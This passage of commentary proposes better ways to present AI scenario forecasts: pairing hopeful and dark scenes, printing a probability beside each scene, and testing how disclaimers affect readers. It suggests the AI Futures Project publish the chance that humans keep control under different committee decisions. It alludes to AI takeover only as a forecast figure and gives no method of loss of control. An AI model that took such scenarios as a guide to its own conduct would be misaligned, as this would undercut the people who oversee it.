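Labels may not be enough, since explaining an event can make it seem more likely even to people who know it was invented. The author should therefore write at least two scenes with equal care, and the hopeful one should include people who resist, make mistakes and change course. Each scene should also carry its own probability, because readers may forget a warning on the first page by the time they reach the ending. An experiment could give some readers a single disclaimer at the start and others a probability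 beside each scene, then ask both groups how likely they think the ending is.

The AI Futures Project already publishes forecasts alongside its stories, but they mostly concern when AI systems will reach certain abilities. To fill this gap, the project would only have to print two figures next to the committee's vote: the chance that humans keep control if the committee continues, and the chance if it stops.
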